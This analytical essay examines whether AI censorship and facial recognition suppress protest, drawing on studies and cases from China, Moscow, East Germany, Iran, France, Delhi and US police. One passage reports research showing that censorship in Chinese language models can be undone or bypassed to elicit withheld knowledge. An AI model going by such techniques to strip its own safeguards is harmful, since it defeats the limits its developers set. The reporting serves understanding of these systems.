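A secret police force may not care that each flagged person in the example is probably innocent, though this would be disastrous for a court trying to convict the right people. Pan told Truex that Chinese officials have strong incentives to accept many false accusations to avoid missing a real threat, and will go as far as mass internment. Missing an organiser can end an official's career if a protest follows.

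False accusations also weaken deterrence less than one would expect from the figures. In the example with one check, an organiser has a 99 percent chance of being on the list and anyone else has a 1 percent chance, so staying out of politics is still by far the safest choice. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that citizens learn from false alarms that compliance doesn't guarantee safety. Some people will certainly conclude this, because nearly everyone they know on the list did nothing. But they would have to misjudge the odds badly to think that organising is no riskier than staying home.

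The larger danger for the government is public anger. A government that lowers its bar for suspicion catches more opponents but also harms more bystanders. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They expect governments to swing between strict and lenient settings, and they give China's Covid policy as an example. Officials enforced strict controls for nearly three years, protests broke out in November 2022, and on 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation. It also detained or put pressure on some protesters.

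The Covid case is better evidence for backlash than for the argument about prediction errors. Health codes wrongly confined some people, but the lockdowns also confined millions whom the system had classified as the rules intended. Pan attributes the backlash to the damage the restrictions did to daily life for a large part of the population. Pan doubts that people would react similarly to surveillance that harms only a small minority while most people mainly notice less street crime. In the example, the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the region's people. If the government stopped them all from taking trains in the same week, it would be much more likely to bring people together than if it questioned them quietly over several months.

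Roberts also raised the possibility that more accurate surveillance would cause less backlash and so strengthen the system. Better AI would then help the government find more organisers while angering fewer other people.

Some of a system's power comes from its reputation. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments exaggerate what AI can do so that people censor themselves. They call this a bluff that can collapse when the AI's failures become common knowledge, and cite psychological research showing that people become less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But trusting a forecast is different from fearing the police. Someone who knows that the cameras miss half the crowd may still not want to take a 50 percent chance of being identified.

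### Models that have read the rest of the world

Yang's 2023 results concern AI that learns from a country's own posts what is sensitive. But a large language model is first trained on text from many countries, including descriptions of strikes, uprisings and underground newspapers. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warned that data from democracies would be valuable to repressive governments for this reason. A censor with a large language model doesn't need thousands of local examples of each forbidden idea, because officials can describe the idea in a sentence and have the model look for it.

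Somebody in China seems to have been working on a language model to sort sensitive content by early 2025. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset for training such a model. It held 133,000 items and, according to Global Voices, instructions for classifying and ranking material in 38 categories, from culture and sports to contentious political subjects. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told TechCrunch that the dataset was "clear evidence" that the government or its affiliates wanted to use language models to improve repression. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that it opposed "groundless attacks and slanders". Nobody has established who made the dataset, and its existence doesn't show how well the resulting system worked or whether anyone used it. By December 2025, however, Ryan and colleagues were reporting that the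 government already used AI for censorship.

Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, examined an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells. They compared its decisions with those of human censors, tested how well it handled disguised keywords, and looked at how it treated collective action and other political threats. They found a notable gap between its decisions and the humans', but concluded that its main strength was profiling users and categorising information on a large scale. A state that wants to stop people from organising may benefit more from knowing who keeps writing about a dispute than from deleting every post about it.

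The censorship that Chinese law requires in public models could make them worse at spotting political content in other people's writing. Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, had refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents or had made mistakes with them. When Pan asked DeepSeek about tickets for a section of the Great Wall, the answer mentioned Mao Zedong and the whole conversation disappeared. If police used the same product to read intercepted messages, it might fail on the ones they cared about.

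More recent tests suggest that this obstacle is easy to remove, because a model can withhold an answer and still retain the knowledge behind it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, researchers asked a censored Chinese model to judge whether its own responses were truthful, and it did nearly as well as an uncensored model. They also found ways to make censored models answer more honestly, including advanced ones such as DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3.5-397B. In July 2026, Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported on an experiment by CTGT, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. CTGT trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused political questions or gave answers favourable to China, to see whether the censorship would carry over. The findings indicated that the censorship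 could be undone.

These tests measured models' knowledge of facts that the Chinese government hides, not their ability to recognise a veiled call to protest. But if outsiders can get past the censorship, the companies that built the models can presumably give the police an uncensored version.

Keeping a censorship system up to date with events is also easier than it sounds. By 2026, language models could often interpret a new joke if they had information about what it referred to. Law's claim that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read" was therefore too strong for them, though it described older classifiers well. As the China Media Project points out, a model running on someone's own computer has no information about yesterday's news. A company that hosts a model, however, can supply it with current information and instructions.

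Law's own example shows how quickly the authorities can respond. In September 2025 a live broadcast picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. When a WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, the message appeared on the user's computer but vanished from their phone, and the colleague never received it. A simple keyword filter could have done that, so the incident is weak evidence about AI, but it does show that censorship can reach private jokes about recent events.

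### Surveillance systems for export, and the people who still run them

People working for China have also used American models. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had caught several Chinese entities using language models to track anti-government posts and smear dissidents, TechCrunch reported. According to Global Voices, the targets included the exiled dissident Cai Xia, and some users produced anti-American comments in Spanish for readers in Latin America. OpenAI has since banned accounts over similar surveillance work. It can report only on the users it catches, and its reports don't show how much the models improved the monitoring.

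A company can cut off access to a model it hosts, and Pan pointed out to Truex that this makes governments relying on foreign models vulnerable. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A government that has downloaded the weights can run the model indefinitely and retrain it to avoid whatever subjects that government forbids. Dissidents who have the hardware can also retrain the model to remove the restrictions.

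China also exports complete systems for watching and filtering internet traffic. Law summarises the research group InterSecLab's analysis of leaked material about them. AI looks for unusual patterns in network data, scores users on their behaviour and flags some users or traffic as suspicious. Human analysts then review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do.

The authoritarian data problem is weaker for surveillance of phone and internet traffic. A frightened person may never post an opinion, but their phone still sends traffic every time they open an app. Patterns in that traffic may reveal who uses tools for avoiding censorship or which phones go silent together. People can hide some of this, for example by leaving their phones at home, but they then lose a convenient way to organise.

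As of March 2026, human reviewers still made the final decisions on major Chinese platforms, at least in ambiguous cases, according to Law. AI did the initial scan, a big change from when people had to read posts to tell a riot in Zengcheng from its lychee harvest. The continued use of human reviewers doesn't show that AI can't make the final decisions. A company may keep them because it needs somebody to blame, or because one mistake about Xi costs more than a year of their salaries.

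It is also unclear whether AI has saved the Chinese government money. Law cites an estimate by a Taiwanese defence institute that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019 on "stability maintenance", the government's term for keeping public order. The official military budget that year was 1,189.9 billion. Censorship probably accounts for only a small part of the total, so even a large saving on censors might not show up in it. A government might also use any savings to watch more people.

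### Opinions that nobody writes down

Language models help leaders least with learning what people are afraid to say. A model can summarise a billion posts overnight, but if people are praising a policy they hate, the summary will make the policy look popular. Adding text from abroad won't correct this, because posts from Toronto don't show what people in Wuhan are afraid to write.

State propaganda also affects AI models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that governments that control the media can influence models' answers through the text used to train them. Fortune (2026) cautioned that this doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models. The imbalance in the available text could be enough to cause the effect. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that Baidu Baike had over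 27 million entries and Chinese Wikipedia 1.3 million, and that ChatGPT praised Mao more when asked in Chinese than in English. An official who asked such a model how citizens felt about the Party might get an answer that repeats the Party's own newspapers.

Chatbots, however, could give governments a new source of information. Someone who would never post about a strike may ask a chatbot whether strikers can be fired, or what happened to a colleague the police took away. If the company keeps those questions and officials can read them, the officials may learn about fears and grievances that never appear on social media. Weibo and the search engine Baidu have both built DeepSeek into their services, according to Global Voices, so many people can ask such questions without a separate app. Once users suspect someone is reading, they may become as careful with chatbots as they are with public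 posts. Until then, a government could learn what worries people while those people still don't know how many others share their worries.

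## Whether surveillance has reduced protest

AI surveillance should reduce protest if it gives rulers the control that Amodei and Ball fear, but make little difference if unreliable data and public anger cancel out its advantages, as Anastasopoulos and Lian expect. Few researchers have measured its effect on protest directly. The most thorough attempt covers an earlier generation of AI, the facial recognition that Chinese police bought between 2013 and 2019, before today's language models were available.

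### What Chinese police bought after unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of government contracts and unrest in China. Their paper, *AI-tocracy*, shares its title with the censorship study by Cao, Li and Yue. From a database of almost three million contracts, they picked out 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province, for example, ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people. Their data on unrest came from GDELT, a project whose software scans news reports worldwide and logs the events they describe, including 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020.

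Unrest led police to buy more facial recognition technology. When unrest in a prefecture, usually a city and its surroundings, rose by one standard deviation, security agencies there bought 0.2 standard deviations more of it in the next quarter. In raw numbers, roughly 18 extra episodes of unrest were followed by less than one extra contract. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest.

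It is difficult to tell whether the technology worked because places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of unrest. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but which police don't control. They gathered 18 weather measures for 344 prefectures and used a statistical procedure to select the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little, but on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, local weather could determine whether a city joined in.

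The researchers then asked whether favourable weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI. In simplified form, their equation was

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + other factors.

Here AI is the amount that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and weather is how favourable conditions were to unrest. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average. The estimates were 0.92 for b and −0.23 for c, so one standard deviation more AI cut the effect of favourable weather by about a quarter. Weather that would add eight episodes of unrest in a prefecture with an average amount of AI would add about six in a prefecture with one standard deviation more. The reduction was more than half when police had also bought cameras, but cameras without AI made no difference.

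Several checks support this result. Facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect, which is evidence against the idea that modern, well-run local governments simply have less unrest. Past unrest and police hiring didn't explain the result either. But police purchases of facial recognition, unlike the weather, weren't random. Police forces that bought more of it may also have recruited more informers or worked more closely with censors, and the data can't fully separate the effects of these measures from the effect of facial recognition.

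The estimate of c is also fairly uncertain. It is significant only at the 10 percent level in the simplest version of the analysis, though it reaches the usual 5 percent level once the researchers adjust for population. The effect in average weather, a, was only −0.008, or about 0.15 fewer episodes per quarter in prefectures that averaged 2.4, and it was indistinguishable from zero with all the adjustments. The study is therefore much better evidence that facial recognition dampens surges of unrest than that it lowers the everyday level. Dampening surges might be enough for a government, since surges are what threaten it.

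Police forces also hired significantly fewer people a year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. This supports the earlier argument that AI lets a state control people with fewer officers, though a force that hires fewer patrol officers still has plenty of them for years.

The count of unrest is the weakest part of the study. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a policy change, and threats, such as threats to boycott. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, considered using GDELT for their own research and found its Chinese data "extremely noisy". Random errors would mostly make an effect harder to detect. A more serious problem would arise if surveillance made witnesses afraid to film a protest or talk to a reporter, because reported unrest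 could then fall even if actual unrest had not. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. They also found similar totals in reports from Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government. Censorship is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but witnesses' fear might explain some of it.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI provides part of the Chinese state's power to coerce, but they don't think it is the main reason for the country's political stability. They also found that the purchases helped the industry grow. Two years after a company won its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, many of them for commercial customers. Such companies were also more likely to start exporting, so unrest in one Chinese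 city may have improved the tools available to police abroad.

### Protests that spread despite the censors

In the same decade, Chinese citizens gained access to Weibo, a microblog that launched in August 2009 and had over 500 million registered users by the end of 2012. Qin and colleagues compared 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 with 2,775 protests between 2006 and 2017 and with 9,525 strikes. The protests, mostly small and local, had been reported by Radio Free Asia. Most of the strikes had been recorded by China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that supported independent unions.

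The researchers wanted to know whether a protest in one city made protests in other cities more likely. They measured how closely two cities were connected by counting how often Weibo users in one reposted messages from the other, leaving out messages about protests and strikes. For each city and day, they then added up the recent protests elsewhere, giving more weight to those in closely connected cities:

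exposure of city i = sum over other cities j of (connection from j to i) × (protests in j over the past two days).

Before Weibo existed, protests had not clearly spread between the cities that it later connected. This suggests that the spread seen later wasn't just due to other things closely connected cities share, such as the same industries. Once people were using Weibo, 100 protests led to about 17 more in other cities within two days, and 100 strikes led to about 12 more strikes. The estimate for strikes is less certain because it weakened in some checks.

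One example began in Guangzhou on 18 January 2013, when a worker wearing a bomb vest protested over unpaid wages and then detonated it, killing one person. Users in nine closely connected cities were the first to repost the news, and three of those cities had protests within two days. Workers in Shanghai detained 18 managers over new labour rules, residents in Shenzhen opposed a polluting factory, and villagers in Shanwei demanded their land back. The researchers found no direct evidence that anyone had coordinated the protests.

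Many small effects of this kind can produce a large wave of protests. In simulations of 2013 without Weibo, the largest wave in a single week reached 11 cities with 6 percent of China's population. In simulations with Weibo, it reached 28 cities with 15 percent, close to what really happened.

Censors had removed most of the posts that could have helped people organise, or users had been too careful to write them. In a random sample of 1,000 posts that mentioned protests, only 15 called for action and two gave a time and place. The rest were mostly news, anger and sympathy. King and colleagues had found that censors tolerated much of the criticism and concentrated on posts that could help people organise, but Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the tolerated posts can still help protests spread. People who read about a strike in another city learn that others are angry and that protest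 is currently possible, and nobody has to tell them where to meet.

### How both findings can be true

The Weibo study's evidence is strongest for the years up to 2013, whereas the data on facial recognition and unrest start in 2014. Between 2014 and 2017, the estimated spread of protests through Weibo fell by about half, while strikes spread almost as much as before. These estimates assume that the connections between cities did not change after the researchers' Weibo data ended. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between protests and strikes to stricter media control, since the central government doesn't regard strikes as a threat to its rule. Facial recognition may have contributed, but they did not test it. Cameras can record strikers' faces as easily as protesters', so the difference seems to reflect what officials chose to suppress more than what the technology could do.

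The studies also measure different links in the same chain. Weibo carried news of unrest into a city, and facial recognition may have affected how many people there acted on it. A small calculation shows how the two could interact. Suppose each protest leads to m others on average, each of those leads to m more, and so on. If m is less than 1, then

total protests from one initial protest = 1 / (1 − m).

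With m at 0.17, as in the Weibo study, one protest grows into about 1.20. If surveillance cut m by a quarter (a guess that borrows the figure from the weather study), the total would fall to about 1.15, too small a change to notice. But if m rose to 0.8 in a national crisis, the same cut would lower it to 0.6 and the total would fall from 5 protests to 2.5. Surveillance could therefore make little difference in a normal year and a large one during a crisis, as long as it worked equally well in both. The argument about authoritarian data gives a reason to doubt that it would, although this may apply less to facial recognition, because people can disguise their opinions more easily than their faces.

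Surveillance can also reduce protest even while the number of protests rises. China Labour Bulletin and the researchers' other sources recorded five times as many strikes in 2014–2017 as in 2007–2013, partly because the sources had become better at finding strikes. There might have been even more strikes without facial recognition.

### Detentions in the Moscow metro

The Chinese data don't cover what police did with the technology after they bought it. The evidence from Moscow has more detail about individuals. The city had live facial recognition on just over 3,000 cameras in September 2017, and on all of its roughly 175,000 cameras three years later.

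On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of this on a public Telegram channel, identified Glukhin in less than two days and arrested him at a metro station on 30 August. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for not notifying the authorities that he would demonstrate with a "quickly (de)assembled object".

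The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. Russian law did not require police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin could not prove that they had used it. The court accepted that they had, because the government didn't deny it and nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly. It added that using the technology against peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect" on free expression and assembly. This is a reasonable judgement, but the court did not measure whether fewer people protested. The Russian government had stopped communicating with the court about the case in March 2022, so the ruling had little chance of changing what the police did.

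Glukhin was willing to protest alone, which in Granovetter's terms gives him a threshold of zero, and police caught him only afterwards. His arrest could deter others, but it did not prevent his protest. Russian police had already been making arrests after protests. *How Russian state uses cameras against protesters*, a report by the Russian human rights group OVD-Info, counted 219 such detentions in 2018. In the Khabarovsk region, it counted another 121 between July and early December 2020, almost twice as many as at the protests themselves.

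By early 2021 police also seemed to be stopping people on their way to protests. Samariddin Radzhabov, who had stood trial in 2019 for throwing a plastic bottle at a police officer, told Reuters (2021) that police detained him in the metro before a rally on 31 January and then let him go. An unnamed law enforcement source told the Russian news agency TASS that the system used a database of regular protesters.

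Russian police made more preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent* cites OVD-Info's count of at least 141 people detained preventively that year. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one had understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them. Reuters' timeline, *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*, shows 37 detentions on Victory Day in May and 43 on Russia Day in June, so more than half of the year's detentions fell on two public holidays. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022), officers told some of the activists that they were on a "Russia Day bulletin", which meant police would have detained them whatever they were doing. Police released several without charge.

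These cases resemble the short detentions that Truex found around Chinese anniversaries, except that the police no longer had to know where to find activists, because the cameras could flag them when they took the train. Officials could also use the same cameras for other purposes by adding new names to the system. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cites reports that police had detained at least seven men in a month after the system flagged them for avoiding mobilisation.

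The Moscow case therefore shows that police can use facial recognition for preemptive repression. It is much weaker evidence that this reduced the number of protests, because Moscow might have had almost as few without facial recognition. OVD-Info says police detained people on "dangerous" days whether or not anyone had planned a protest, so some detentions could not have prevented one. A database of regular protesters also can't identify somebody who has never protested. And Russians had other reasons to be afraid in 2022, including prison terms of three to 15 years for spreading what the state considered false information about the army.

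### What informers did to East Germany

East Germany ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. In the 1980s, about one percent of the population secretly informed for the Stasi, the ministry for state security, while keeping their ordinary jobs and friends. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) examines how this surveillance affected people after German reunification in 1990.

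Places with more informers might already have been different, for example by having more dissidents, so the researchers compared neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. Each district's Stasi office decided how heavily to recruit, but the central government made nearly all other policy. These counties therefore had different numbers of informers but were otherwise governed in much the same way.

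A one standard deviation increase in the density of informers, which is more than a third of the average density, had these effects after reunification:

- trust in strangers fell by 0.1 standard deviations
- willingness to retaliate against people who had behaved badly rose by 0.18 standard deviations
- monthly income fell by 84 euros
- the share of time that people spent unemployed rose by 1.4 percentage points

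People from heavily spied-on counties were also less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. In the final version of the study, published in 2021, Lichter and colleagues again found persistently lower trust.

The study did not measure protest. Heavy surveillance did not save the East German government. Dissent grew during the 1980s, and the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. But the study implies that people who have learned to distrust one another will probably find it harder to organise long after the informers have gone, so a fall in protest caused by surveillance might outlast the surveillance.

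It is uncertain whether cameras would do the same damage. East Germans who discovered an informer had usually been betrayed by a colleague or a friend, but someone who fears a camera in the metro can still trust the friend standing next to them. The AI personas that Ball imagines joining private chat groups would be much more like Stasi informers. If activists suspected that any new member might be an AI run by the police, they might stop admitting strangers, which would limit how large their movement could grow.

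### Protests in 2025 and 2026

Belarus is the clearest recent case of a protest that never began. Hundreds of thousands of people marched after the disputed presidential election of August 2020, but almost nobody protested when President Alexander Lukashenko claimed another landslide in January 2025. Between the two elections, police used old photographs and videos to track down marchers, and arrested people for subscribing to banned Telegram channels. But the government also imprisoned or drove abroad most of the opposition's leaders and many of its supporters. Digital records helped police choose whom to arrest, but nobody can tell how much they did beyond that to prevent protest.

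In Georgia, surveillance made protest more expensive without ending it. Crowds began gathering in Tbilisi every night in late November 2024, after the government suspended its effort to join the European Union. The authorities used facial recognition to identify people who blocked the main avenue, and in December 2024 parliament raised the fine for doing so from 500 to 5,000 lari, more than two months' pay for many Georgians. Fining people identified this way is close to automatic punishment, which would remove the safety of a large crowd. A year after the protests began, people were still coming every evening, though in much smaller numbers, and the government had not changed course. Some of those who stopped coming had probably grown tired, as protesters often do even without surveillance.

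People in China also still protest suddenly, as they did against the Covid restrictions in 2022. In August 2025, a video of teenagers beating a girl spread online in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan province. Many people thought the police had punished the attackers too lightly, and a large crowd formed outside government offices. Police broke it up by force. Nobody had spent weeks planning the protest, so software had no organiser to find in advance, and censors had little time to keep the news from spreading locally. But the protest was also easy to contain, because it had no organisation to continue it the next week or take it to another city.

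Iran has been the largest test of whether surveillance prevents protest. The government had used cameras for years to identify women who broke its headscarf rules, but in late December 2025 a protest by Tehran shopkeepers over the collapsing currency grew into a national uprising within two weeks. The government cut off the internet, and security forces killed thousands of people. Neither would have been necessary if the state could reliably stop people from organising. Surveillance may matter more after a protest, when police have time to work through recordings and phone data. By October, Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) was describing a "new era of repression".

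Iranians still acted together, however. On 16 September 2026, shopkeepers in several western cities closed their businesses to mark four years since Mahsa Amini's death in police custody, which had set off the protests of 2022. Security forces spread out across the cities, according to videos and messages sent to Iran International, an opposition-leaning broadcaster (*Security forces deploy as shops in western Iran strike*, 2026). The authorities can find out who owns a closed shop without facial recognition, but the owners took part anyway, perhaps because each could expect the others to do so on that date, and because it is harder to punish a whole street of shopkeepers than one marcher.

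These cases show that a heavily surveilled population can still form a large crowd, at least with current technology. Surveillance may have made such crowds rarer or shorter-lived. The cases can't show whether it has, because each government used violence, arrests or censorship along with its cameras, and protests that reach the international news are unusual.

### Fewer protests or less discontent

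An empty square may mean that people are satisfied, that they are afraid, or that police stopped them on the way. Kuran's model implies that satisfied and frightened people can look exactly the same to an observer, but they would behave very differently if the surveillance failed. A count of protests can't tell these situations apart. It has to be combined with information about what people privately think and how often they try to organise:

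| Private discontent | Attempts to organise | Street protests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | Fall | People have less to complain about |
| Unchanged | Fall | Fall | Surveillance or punishment deters them |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Fall | Police stop protests before they start |
| Unchanged | Move to strikes or closed shops | Fall | People have found a safer way to act |

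Beraja and colleagues come closest to separating these explanations. Their result is hard to explain by greater satisfaction with the government, since a day's weather is unlikely to change what people think of it. But the result can't distinguish the effect of fear from that of preventive arrests. Fear can disappear quickly if people see that thousands of others have gone out to protest, whereas preventive arrests work only as long as the police know whom to detain.

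Researchers can measure private discontent with a list experiment, which lets people admit to an opinion without revealing it individually. Half of the respondents see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three and a sensitive one, such as "I would like the president to resign". Then

share who agree with the sensitive statement = average count with four statements − average count with three.

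If the averages are 1.8 and 1.4, about 40 percent of respondents want the president to resign, though nobody can tell which ones. The method needs large samples, and it fails if people are too frightened to answer any survey honestly.

Attempts to organise are harder to measure. Police records of planned protests and of the people police detained or warned beforehand would help most, but governments rarely release them. The security alerts that Andirin, Neggers and colleagues collected are a partial substitute.

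The best test would combine these measures in a country whose cities began using the same surveillance system at different times. Researchers would need to know when police in each city began using it, because a contract only shows that they paid for it. They could then compare cities that had the system with cities that didn't have it yet, before and after each date. If protests began to fall when police began using the system, while discontent stayed the same, surveillance would be the likely cause. If police introduced the system in response to unrest, researchers would still need to use something like the weather to separate cause from effect.

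Even counting protests in China has become harder. The government publishes no figures, and the two main sources Qin and colleagues used both stopped work in 2025. China Labour Bulletin closed in June, and Radio Free Asia suspended its news production at the end of October after losing its American funding. Their records cover the years when police were buying facial recognition, but end just as language models were coming into use for censorship and surveillance.

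## Surveillance of protest in democracies, including protest about AI

Police in democracies also watch protesters, including, in recent years, some who were protesting about AI. How much this affects coordination depends on whether the police deter people from taking part or prevent a protest, and they can collect information for years without doing either.

### Police and the opponents of data centres

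In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center warned that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking AI data centres around Philadelphia. The centre, housed in the city's police department, is one of many fusion centres, which share intelligence between local, state and federal agencies. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, published what the centre's staff had found in news reports and on social media. The examples included an unnamed person who had written of wanting to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme, and references to the anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*.

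The centre acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans for an attack. It still told police agencies across the country that three planned data centres could become targets of protest, and it listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects speech and peaceful assembly, so the centre treated legal protest as a possible sign of terrorism.

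American police generally don't need a warrant to read public posts. A federal regulation restricts what federally funded criminal intelligence databases may keep about people's political views, but a bulletin that doesn't name the people who wrote the posts may fall outside it. In this case, police collected and circulated information, but the bulletin could hardly have deterred anyone before Sledge and Biddle revealed it in June 2026. It could still affect how an officer treats residents who oppose a data centre at a planning meeting.

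Other American systems record where people go. Flock, a company that sells licence-plate cameras, lets police in one town search records from cameras in many others. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, examined logs of the reasons officers gave for their searches, and reported in November 2025 that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches in connection with protests. Some agencies may have been investigating particular crimes, but a search around a protest can also produce a list of people who drove there. Bondank (2026) argues in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* that the company has built a system that can track dissenters.

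Phones give a more complete record. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police normally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location history from a phone company. But the Defense Department and other federal agencies maintain that they can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers, who collect much of it through apps. Platformer reports that the Trump administration is already using AI for domestic monitoring. An agency's ability to buy location data doesn't show that it has used the data against a particular protest, whereas plate-reader logs do record protest-related searches.

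### France in the autumn of 2026

On 21 September students began protesting outside a secondary school in Créteil, near Paris, over teacher shortages, decaying buildings and the software that allocates university places. The yellow vests, a movement that began in 2018 over fuel taxes, joined them on 17 October, when the Interior Ministry counted 550,000 marchers. Mushro writes in *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* (2026) that the government responded with algorithmic cameras, app takedowns and spyware on organisers' phones.

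The evidence for facial recognition is better than for spyware. French police can compare a face in a video with photographs in a national file of people from past criminal investigations. The file can include people who passed through a police station but were never prosecuted. *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026), by the anti-surveillance group La Quadrature du Net, says the footage comes from street cameras, shops, drones and, above all, the thousands of videos protesters post themselves. The group cites a report that police used facial recognition up to a million times in 2024, for all purposes. It considers the legal basis very doubtful, although France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected its challenge in 2022.

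France's parliament first authorised algorithmic cameras as an experiment for the 2024 Paris Olympics. It allowed them to detect events such as sudden crowd movements but excluded facial recognition. Police can use this kind of software to see where a crowd is forming, but not to identify the people in it.

Spyware would be much more intrusive, because it can expose an organiser's private messages and contacts. Mushro's claim about it appears in an opinion article and remains unconfirmed. French law allows intelligence services to hack phones to prevent collective violence that seriously threatens public peace, if the prime minister authorises it. CIVICUS Monitor reports that rights groups objected to a 2025 law against drug trafficking because it authorises police to switch on cameras and microphones remotely and in secret. Statewatch's *How the “war on drugs” is turbo-charging surveillance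 powers* argues that the law is broad enough to be used against dissent. None of this shows that anyone hacked the organisers of the 2026 protests.

Police identified some protesters without AI. In Brest, they requisitioned school photo directories. *Derrière le scandale des trombinoscopes à Brest, la collaboration à bas bruit* (Migevant-Lepine, 2026) found that they had arrested several students inside their schools or after identifying them from such a directory. For *Mouvement lycéen*, Carré (2026) obtained internal documents from schools around Rouen. These described efforts to identify and punish students who had joined blockades, and suggested that the schools were working closely with police. Facial recognition can extend this kind of matching from the few hundred faces a head teacher can recognise to strangers across the country.

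Before the next national protest, on 24 October, President Emmanuel Macron recommended against demonstrating in the coming days. The authorities raised the number of officers from 60,000 to 70,000 and banned gatherings in parts of many cities. Deleurence (2026), in *Manifestations du 24 octobre*, describes a ban on a properly declared union march in Montpellier and another ban that stopped union members from handing out leaflets in Grenoble. These measures prevented some collective action, but through legal orders and police officers, not AI.

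The ministry counted 410,000 marchers on the 24th, a quarter fewer than a week earlier. The CGT, a large union, counted nearly 800,000 and thought turnout was as high as before, according to Yaktu's *Le 24 octobre, la mobilisation nationale se poursuit sous un dispositif* (2026). Even if the ministry was right, fear of surveillance is only one possible reason for the drop. Bans, violence the week before and tiredness could also have kept people away.

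Protesters continued to organise in the open. *Carte gratuite, Telegram et BitChat* (Boero, 2026) describes channels on messaging apps and a shared online map of 662 planned events. BitChat, which passes messages directly between nearby phones, reached the top of the App Store. A public map helps create common knowledge of the plans, but it also shows the police where to go. The government said it had reached an "agreement" with social networks and online marketplaces to remove some content, which La Quadrature du Net calls censorship outside the law.

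### Cameras at a student protest in Delhi

Tens of thousands of students protested in Delhi in June and July 2026 after officials cancelled the results of India's national medical entrance exam over a suspected leak. They wanted the education minister to resign. The journalists Inzamam and Kar covered the protests and saw AI-enabled cameras along the streets, a surveillance tower in the middle of the site, several drones, and photographers working for the police (*In Modi's India, somebody is always watching*, 2026). A police van with eight cameras compared faces with police databases in real time.

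William Tharien, a 19-year-old student who regularly attended the protests, said he always felt watched. He said he had seen police detain students at a metro station after recognising their bags or the style of their masks from footage. If those students were on their way to the protest, this was preemptive repression, as in the Moscow metro. But this is one witness's account, and police can recognise a bag without facial recognition.

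India's 2023 data protection law offers protesters little protection because it lets the government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as public order. Even with the cameras, the police still resorted to tear gas and pellet guns, and the demonstrations continued for weeks despite both. The intimidation Tharien describes was real, but he, at least, kept coming back.

### Companies that watch their critics

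People who campaign against AI development may also attract the attention of the companies they criticise. In September 2026 The American Prospect published an investigation of Anthropic by the reporter Daniel Boguslaw, based on the company's job advertisements and a podcast interview with members of its security team. One advertisement sought a specialist to investigate "global threats" and listed activism among them, alongside terrorism, crime and spying by foreign states.

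In the interview, an Anthropic security manager said that Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about unfolding events, had once warned the team that organisers had moved a protest forward. The team had about an hour to find an executive another route and a service entrance to the hotel. Another manager said the goal was to move from reacting to events towards predicting and preventing threats. Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic did not respond to The Prospect's request for comment.

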